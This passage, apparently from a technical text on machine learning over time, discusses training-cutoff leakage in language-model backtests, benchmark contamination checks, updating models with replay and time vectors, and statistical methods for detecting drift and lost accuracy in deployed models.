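| Names in changed Wikipedia passages | 4% |
| Names in unchanged Wikipedia passages | 3% |
| Documentation for NumPy, first released in 1995 | 1% |
| Answers on a mathematics site | 0% |

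For general web pages, the later text was on average about three years newer than the training text. Some of that rise may come from changes in page formatting rather than in facts.

General skills depend much less on recent text. On 22 standard tests of general knowledge and language understanding, a model trained only on web text from May 2013 scored 48.5. After updates through July 2024, with four times as much text in total, it scored 50.1. The model was small, however, and the tests were fairly simple. The mathematics questions in *Test of Time*, described below, are a harder test of whether reasoning holds up after the cutoff.

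### Leakage through pretraining

Even a correct time-ordered split can leak information from the future. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model released in 2025 on financial news from 2015–2018 and tests it on news from 2019–2020. Every fine-tuning example is older than every test example, but the pretraining text describes how share prices fell in March 2020. The malware detectors built on language models in earlier sections had the same problem, and the frozen text encoders may have had it too.

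The rule for a fair split therefore needs another condition. If c is the cutoff of the test and k is the date of the newest text used anywhere in building the model, then:

$$k \le c$$

A test for leakage should set k to the date of the newest document in the training data. The effective cutoff is not safe for this, because a model with an effective cutoff in 2019 can still have learned from some documents written in 2023. The effective cutoff helps to judge how outdated a model is.

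*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier studies suggesting that knowledge of later events may leak into a model's answers even when the prompt tells it to ignore those events. Hiding company names reduces this leakage but can also remove information the model legitimately needs.

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of two models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 versions used only text published before 2000, and each later version was made by training the previous one on another year of text. The 1999 ChronoBERT scored 84.7 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 85.5 for the 2024 version, although both were fine-tuned on modern examples for those tests.

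To check for leaks, He, Lv and colleagues asked each version of ChronoBERT to fill in the name of the president who took office after a given election. No version correctly named a first-time president elected after its cutoff. In a follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), they fine-tuned ChronoGPT to follow instructions and asked it to complete sentences about major events. Its versions correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about events after them. This check can't rule out subtler leaks, because the fine-tuning examples were written more recently and another language model had filtered out those that referred to anything after 1999.

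These models allow a clean backtest, which tests how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. In the first study, a regression predicted the next day's share returns from each model's features of news headlines. In the second, the researchers asked the model directly whether a headline was good or bad for the company. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average yearly return divided by its standard deviation.

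| How the model was used | Model | Text from after the test dates? | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, 2008–2023 | ChronoBERT, previous year's version | No | 4.80 |
| Features, 2008–2023 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Yes | 4.90 |
| Direct question, 2007–2023 | ChronoGPT-Instruct, previous year's version | No | 0.95 |
| Direct question, 2007–2023 | Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion weights | Yes | 1.53 |
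| Direct question, 2007–2023 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Yes | 1.76 |
| Direct question, 2007–2023 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Yes | 0.38 |

He and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that leakage is modest. Llama 3.1 is over 50 times the size of ChronoBERT and was trained on later text, so if both help, their combined effect is still small here. From the direct questions, they conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage (0.95 divided by 1.76 and by 1.53).

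That minimum is rough, because a Sharpe ratio measured over 16 years of daily returns has a standard error of about 0.25, which is large next to 0.95. The models also differ in ability, not just leakage, and the smallest Llama did worse than ChronoGPT-Instruct even though its training text was more recent. A better comparison is between versions of ChronoGPT-Instruct. The 2024 version was trained on text covering the whole test period but was not consistently the best, which is further evidence that leakage was modest in this task.

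Leakage can be much larger in other tasks. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested five larger language models on the shares of five very large companies, using a method that weakens the influence of memorised outcomes when a model generates an answer. For the most affected model, the method reduced average returns by 67% on dates covered by the pretraining data. For the three largest models, it changed the average Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.10 on data from 2025, after their training text ended, so the method probably did not just make them worse at trading. A model is more likely to have memorised the price history of a few famous companies than the next-day returns of thousands of smaller ones.

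### Does a drop after the cutoff prove contamination?

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. A common check compares the model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff. If accuracy is lower on the later questions, researchers often conclude that the model had memorised answers to the earlier ones.

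Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that the result depends on how researchers write the questions. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, and used the language model o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. They then tested eight models with stated cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

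Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 16 results as independent although the eight models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may have produced easier questions. Even so, the result is evidence that the models' reasoning still worked on theorems published after their training.

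They then made a different kind of question from the same source by removing words from papers' abstracts and asking models to fill them in. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse after their cutoffs. On papers from the new collection, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on programming problems in LiveCodeBench that dated from after their training cutoff. When o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions, there was no longer a clear drop.

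To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. So training on a paper doesn't always help a model much with a reworded question, and the absence of a drop doesn't show that the source papers were missing from the training data.

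A drop in accuracy after the training cutoff doesn't prove contamination either. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on multiple-choice questions about dated news events, and all three did worse on events after their cutoffs. We would expect this from a model that simply lacks the later facts. Later questions may also be harder, or cover topics that were rare in the training text.

Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps to separate these explanations. Suppose one model's training ends in 2023 and another's in 2025:

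| Questions published in | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before both cutoffs | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| 2024, between the cutoffs | 50% | 64% | 14 points |

Both models answer the same questions, as in a column of a drift matrix. If harder questions lower both scores equally, the extra 8 points come from the newer model's later training data. Those points could reflect useful new knowledge or memorised answers. Rewording the questions helps to tell which, because it should reduce the benefit of memorising more than the benefit of understanding.

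Averaging over years can also hide a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on dated programming problems and found no sudden fall. But each point on its curves is the average for all problems from a given year onward. Suppose a model scores 60% on each year's problems from 2020 to 2023 and 40% on those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems each year. The averages starting from 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 are then 53%, 52%, 50%, 47% and 40%. This makes the abrupt 20-point fall look more gradual, so separate scores for each year would be a better test.

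### Updating instead of starting again

The simplest way to update a language model is to continue pretraining it on newer text. Li and colleagues compared this with training from scratch about every two years. The continued models trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on the remaining 330 billion, split equally among the next 113 months. The table gives the average regret (log-perplexity relative to the common reference model) on general web pages, where lower is better.

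| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated on new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updated on half new and half old text, with smaller steps over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new text gave the best results for the current month, but the models got worse at predicting older text. Mixing in old text, a method called replay, almost eliminated this problem. With replay, the updated model matched or beat the series of models trained from scratch and took 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage on current text comes from its monthly updates, since the newest model trained from scratch could be two years old.

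The saving applies to a team that needs an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. The last model trained from scratch used about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated one, so a team that needed a single model in July 2024 and had no old one to build on would do better to train from scratch. Updated models trained on 220 billion tokens did slightly worse on general web pages than the series trained from scratch.

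How much old text to include depends on the subject. Replaying old text improved predictions of mathematics answers and NumPy documentation but worsened predictions of Stack Overflow answers and PyTorch documentation. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. For NumPy, training from scratch still beat every method of updating. The size of the updates also matters, as it did for warm starts in smaller networks. The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates without replay was one thirtieth of the rate used in the original pretraining.

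A cheaper approach combines the weights of models from different years. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one pretrained model separately on each year's data. They defined a year's "time vector" as the change in the weights:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Averaging the time vectors for two years and adding the result to the pretrained weights can give a model for the years in between. In identifying politicians' parties, the models for 2015 and 2020 had average F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70 on the intervening years. The model built from their averaged vectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.83 for models trained on each target year. On news summaries, the averaged model scored only 0.3 points higher than the better of the two single-year models.

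For a later year, k, with no labels, they started from a model trained on labels from year j and added the difference between language models trained on unlabelled text from the two years:

$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1 \tau_j + \alpha_2 \tau_k^{\text{LM}} - \alpha_3 \tau_j^{\text{LM}}$$

This usually improved performance, and the gain was larger when the two years were further apart. But Nylund and colleagues tried hundreds of values for the three α's and reported the best result for each target year, which requires labels from that year. Rescaling the old vector alone also helped on many tasks, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the date.

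Averaging the weights of the models from every year did not produce a good general model. On the party task, the averaged model scored 0.61, while the best single-year model scored 0.71 and a model trained on all the years together scored 0.79. This result and the failed attempts to extrapolate weights described earlier suggest that arithmetic on weights is most useful for filling gaps between known periods.

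Retrieval adds current documents to the model's input without changing its weights. It works well when the documents contain the missing fact, as in the 2009 news questions. But *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that models with search may not detect that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. If someone asks how much they can pay into a pension, the model may answer with an old limit without searching for the current one.

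Retrieval doesn't update a labelling rule learned in fine-tuning unless the documents make the new rule clear. A classifier that learned to identify politicians' parties from 2015 tweets may still misread tweets from 2020, even if its input includes a current news article. Retrieval also can't make a backtest fair, because it adds information to the model's input without removing what the model learned about later events.

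## Can failure be noticed before new labels arrive?

A lender waits a year to learn who defaults, but new applications arrive every day. Several methods use such unlabelled inputs to check for signs that a model's accuracy has fallen. Each depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, because inputs alone do not determine accuracy.

### Two futures with the same inputs

Suppose a lender receives four kinds of applicant in equal numbers. The table shows what the model predicts for each kind and what happens in two possible futures.

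| Applicant | Prediction | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, no missed bills | Repay | Repays | Repays |
| Salaried, missed bills | Repay | Repays | Defaults |
| Self-employed, no missed bills | Repay | Repays | Defaults |
| Self-employed, missed bills | Default | Defaults | Repays |

The model is 100% accurate in future A and 25% accurate in future B. The applications, the predictions and the model's confidence are the same in both, so a monitor that uses only these will raise an alarm in both futures or in neither. A detector that labels its own training data has the same limit, since its labels depend only on the inputs.

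Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine the new accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible P(y|x) for the new data. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the new inputs all occur in the old data. Label shift is another, but the two can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

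In the earlier missed-bill example, 10% of borrowers default and 24% have a missed bill. The best model predicts "repay" for everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose 32% of new applicants have a missed bill. Under covariate shift, 25% of them default, as before, and so do 5.3% of the others:

$$\text{error} = 0.32 \times 0.25 + 0.68 \times 0.053 = 11.6\%$$

Under label shift, the same 32% implies a default rate of 30%, as calculated earlier, so the model's error is 30%. The lender can't tell from the applications which of the two is right.

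### Tests for changed inputs

The most common monitors test whether the inputs have changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these tests on images. Most of the tests first reduce each image to a few numbers, then compare the old and new distributions of those numbers.

The best method overall used the probabilities that the classifier itself gives to each class. For each of the K classes, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions:

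$$Z = \max_z \, |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

F(z) is the share of images whose probability for that class is at most z. Because K tests give K chances of a false alarm, Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, raising an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/K.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly, using a similarity score k that is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

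$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x_{\text{old}}, x'_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}\,k(x_{\text{new}}, x'_{\text{new}}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}})$$

One approach measures the difference between old and new inputs. The measure is zero if old cases resemble new ones as much as cases from the same period resemble each other. Another approach trains a "domain classifier" to tell old inputs from new ones, and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than chance on held-out cases.

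The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each approach detected. The shifts included added noise, rotated images and missing examples of one class.

| New images | KS tests on the classifier's outputs | Best MMD version | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | – | 67% |

More data also make the tests sensitive to harmless changes. In one experiment, the old photos showed objects from one side and the new photos showed them from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

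Suppose, for example, that the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 21%, which lowers the earlier loan model's accuracy by only 0.35 points. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new applications, the rise in the share is about half a standard error, so a test will usually miss it. With 100,000 of each, the rise is 5.5 standard errors, and a test will almost certainly detect it.

Lenders often measure the size of a change instead, using the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the values of an input into bins and compares each bin's old share $p_i$ with its new share $q_i$:

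$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026) tested this rule in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, using census data with 14 inputs and simulating 30 days without drift. With 50 cases a day, the rule raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it raised none. Small samples trigger false alarms because chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/50 = 0.18 with ten bins and 50 new cases, which is close to the 0.2 threshold.

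In the same study, KS tests gave false alarms on an average of less than one day every two months. Singh reports identical results with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the software probably applied it both times. Without the correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about half of all days. When Singh made the applicants 20 years older, KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings almost never did.

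### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A second kind of method estimates the accuracy itself. The simplest version averages the model's confidence in its predictions. If the average is 0.85 and the model is well calibrated, it is right 85% of the time. But networks often stay too confident on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the estimate too high.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts unconfident predictions instead of averaging. Let s(x) be the model's confidence on input x. On held-out labelled data from the old period, ATC finds the threshold t for which the share of cases below t equals the error rate. It then applies the same threshold to the new inputs:

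$$P_{\text{old}}\bigl(s(x) < t\bigr) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(x) < t\bigr)$$

Suppose a model is wrong on 120 of 1,000 old loans. The threshold is set at 0.71 because the model's confidence is below that on 120 of those loans. If its confidence is below 0.71 on 200 of 1,000 new applications, its estimated accuracy on them is 80%.

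Some of the 120 unconfident predictions will be right, and some of the confident ones will be wrong. ATC assumes that these two groups are still the same size in the new period.

Under concept shift, the number of applicants below the threshold no longer matches the number of errors. Suppose the new applicants look exactly like the old ones, so 120 in 1,000 again fall below the threshold and ATC gives 88%. But the model predicts repayment for 100 applicants who would have repaid under the old conditions and now default because of a recession. The true accuracy is therefore 78%. ATC would still give 88% if there were 300 such applicants.

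The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. In the last column, the estimated error is the rate at which two separately trained copies of the network disagree.

| New data | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photos | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
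| Animals, new subtypes of known classes | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes of known classes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was off by 11 to 18 points when familiar classes contained new subtypes. Such subtypes can easily appear over time, for example when a new generation of laptops replaces the old one.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar spread in a newer test, where ATC's average error ranged from about 3 points on one classification task to about 36 on another. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the largest error to about 27 points. An estimate that is typically 3 points off can reveal a 10-point fall in accuracy but not a 2-point one, and a team without labels can't know whether the error on its own task is that small.

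### Alarms for harmful change

The third kind of method tracks the loss and ignores changes that don't raise it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* describes the basic version, which needs labels. The team chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in loss it is willing to ignore. It calculates an upper confidence limit $U_0$ for the old loss and, after each new label, a lower confidence limit $L_t$ for the new loss. It raises an alarm when:

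$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the error on old loans was 12%, with an upper limit of 14.5%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm sounds once the lender can be confident that the error on new loans exceeds 19.5%.

Because the lender checks repeatedly, the method uses a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a chosen probability. With an ordinary confidence limit, if each of 12 monthly checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%. With a confidence sequence, if the loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, say 5%, however often the lender checks. The loss must have a fixed maximum, but the guarantee needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

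When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average loss since deployment, which can respond slowly. If a model has a 12% error for two years and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes more than nine months to exceed 17%, even with no sampling noise. A team can avoid this by starting a new test every month and acting on the first alarm. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm when δ = 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related scheme, the expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

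Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many labels from a second model. In its simplest form, the estimated loss is:

$$\hat R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(f(\tilde x_j), \tilde y_j)}_{\text{second model's labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \ell(f(x_i), \tilde y_i)\bigr]}_{\text{correction from true labels}}$$

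Here $\tilde y$ is a label from the second model and y is a true one. Suppose the error on 1,500 unlabelled cases is 10% when measured against the second model's labels. On 100 cases with true labels, the error is 11% against the second model's labels and 16% against the true ones. The corrected estimate is 10 + (16 − 11) = 15%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, even under concept shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones.

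In one test, noise in the images increased until the loss passed the tolerance at step 600. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, modestly earlier than the method using only true labels, which raised one at about step 800. A method using no true labels never raised an alarm. The tests allowed a lenient 25% chance of a false alarm.

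In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no new labels. They train a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and raise an alarm when it flags too many new cases. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become a larger share of all cases after deployment, which a team would need labels to check.

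One test of the method used US census data. Models were each trained on one state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then applied to data from the other states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably small. The test also mixes differences between places with changes over time, so it doesn't measure how well the method detects the effect of time alone.

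### Does input drift predict lost accuracy?

Engineers commonly monitor input drift as a substitute for measuring accuracy, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that drift and accuracy are only weakly correlated. One reason is that the same shift can harm one model but not another, as Vela and colleagues found, while a test that uses only the inputs gives both models the same result.

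Input tests can also miss a harmful shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a newer set of photos that was collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 dataset but on which classifiers are known to do worse. Given 50 of these photos, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the shift 12% of the time, barely more than the 10% false-alarm rate it was set to allow.

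Their own method, D3M, detected it 74% of the time. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the network's last layer and raises an alarm if any of them disagrees with the main model unusually often. On hospital data from 2018 onwards, the accuracy of a model trained on earlier patients barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. But its results vary a lot from run to run. Given 50 patients from a heart-disease dataset, it detected 69% of harmful shifts, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

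The hospital study by Fernández-Narro and colleagues offers more support for monitoring the inputs. It covers 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. The researchers grouped the 12 years by how similar their inputs were, and separately by how well mortality models trained on one year worked on the others. Both groupings showed the split described earlier, around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The two groupings matched more closely than chance would predict in 23 of 24 comparisons (P = .02 or .03), and the other had P = .08.

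Those P values overstate the match because the test treats the years as independent. If the inputs and the models' performance had both changed slowly for unrelated reasons, grouping the years by either one would still give an early and a late block. Two boundaries placed at random among the 11 gaps between years would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The match with a known event is more convincing, although the database's anonymised dates can be off by a year.

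The study looked back over the whole period and did not measure how often an alarm would have been false or missed. It also covers only one major change, which hospitals knew about in advance. A hospital that kept a list of planned changes to its codes, equipment and software could have tested its model before October 2015 without a drift detector. Some of the drift came from the records rather than the patients. For example, cardiovascular procedures seemed to become rarer after the switch, probably because the new system files some of them under other headings.

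Other hospital researchers have tried continuous monitoring. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a system that applies MMD to a classifier's outputs in 14-day windows, about the length of an average hospital stay.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared detectors on artificial data streams where the true change was known. Each stream had a concept shift, a pure covariate shift or no change. DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN track the model's errors, so they need labels. D3, a domain classifier, uses only inputs. Oda's detector checks separately for changes in P(x) and in P(y|x), and needs labels for the second.

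| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | 5% |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of one type of concept shift |
| D3 | 0% | 100% of concept shifts |
| Oda's detector | 0% | 0% |

D3's result is a practical example of the limit described at the start of this section. The error-based detectors can detect concept shift, but they were hard to tune. When Oda tuned Page–Hinkley to give no false alarms on streams without change, it missed every case of one type of concept shift. DDM gave false alarms at every setting.

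Oda's detector was slower than most, taking 500 to 1,650 cases to respond. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, it detected concept shift exactly 1,000 cases later. Its perfect scores come from only ten runs per stream, and zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) adds that such comparisons depend on which model produces the errors and how researchers count repeated alarms.

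Knowing the type of shift can avoid unnecessary labeling. After the pure covariate shift, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. A policy of retraining after every drift alarm would have used those labels for this small gain.

### What a few hundred labels can settle

For many tasks, an expert can label a new case within minutes, as with an X-ray or a suspicious app. A team can then measure the current accuracy directly by labelling a random sample. Suppose a model is right on 340 of 400 cases, or 85%. The 95% interval is:

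$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} = 0.85 \pm 0.035$$

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 81.5% and 88.5%. This range is valid under any kind of shift, including the concept shift that ATC and D3 missed. Even 400 labels would easily distinguish the two futures in the first table.

Small losses take many more labels. To narrow the interval to ±2 points, the team needs about 1,225. But if accuracy has fallen from 85% to exactly 83%, a sample of that size would reveal the fall only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of labels is:

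$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.17}}{0.85 - 0.83}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}580$$

By the same formula, detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 430 labels, and detecting a fall of 10 points takes about 110. These figures hold only if the team knows the old accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate the old accuracy from a sample of the same size, detecting a 2-point fall takes about 5,300 labels in each period. A team that repeats the audit every month should also use a confidence sequence, for the reason given above.

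The sample labelled to estimate accuracy has to be random. Labelling the least certain cases is a good way to improve a malware detector, but accuracy on those cases would underestimate the detector's overall accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this helped to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual cases.

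Rare outcomes are harder to audit. If 2.9% of patients die, 400 random admissions will include about 12 deaths. If a model predicts 9 of those 12, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The hospital can narrow this interval by sampling patients with a high predicted risk more often, then weighting each sampled patient by the inverse of their probability of being sampled.

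An audit can't make a lender's labels arrive sooner. Even a random sample of completed loans describes applicants from at least a year ago. The lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, unless it approves a small random share of them. Missed first payments show up within weeks and can serve as an early warning, but only if they still predict default as well as they used to.
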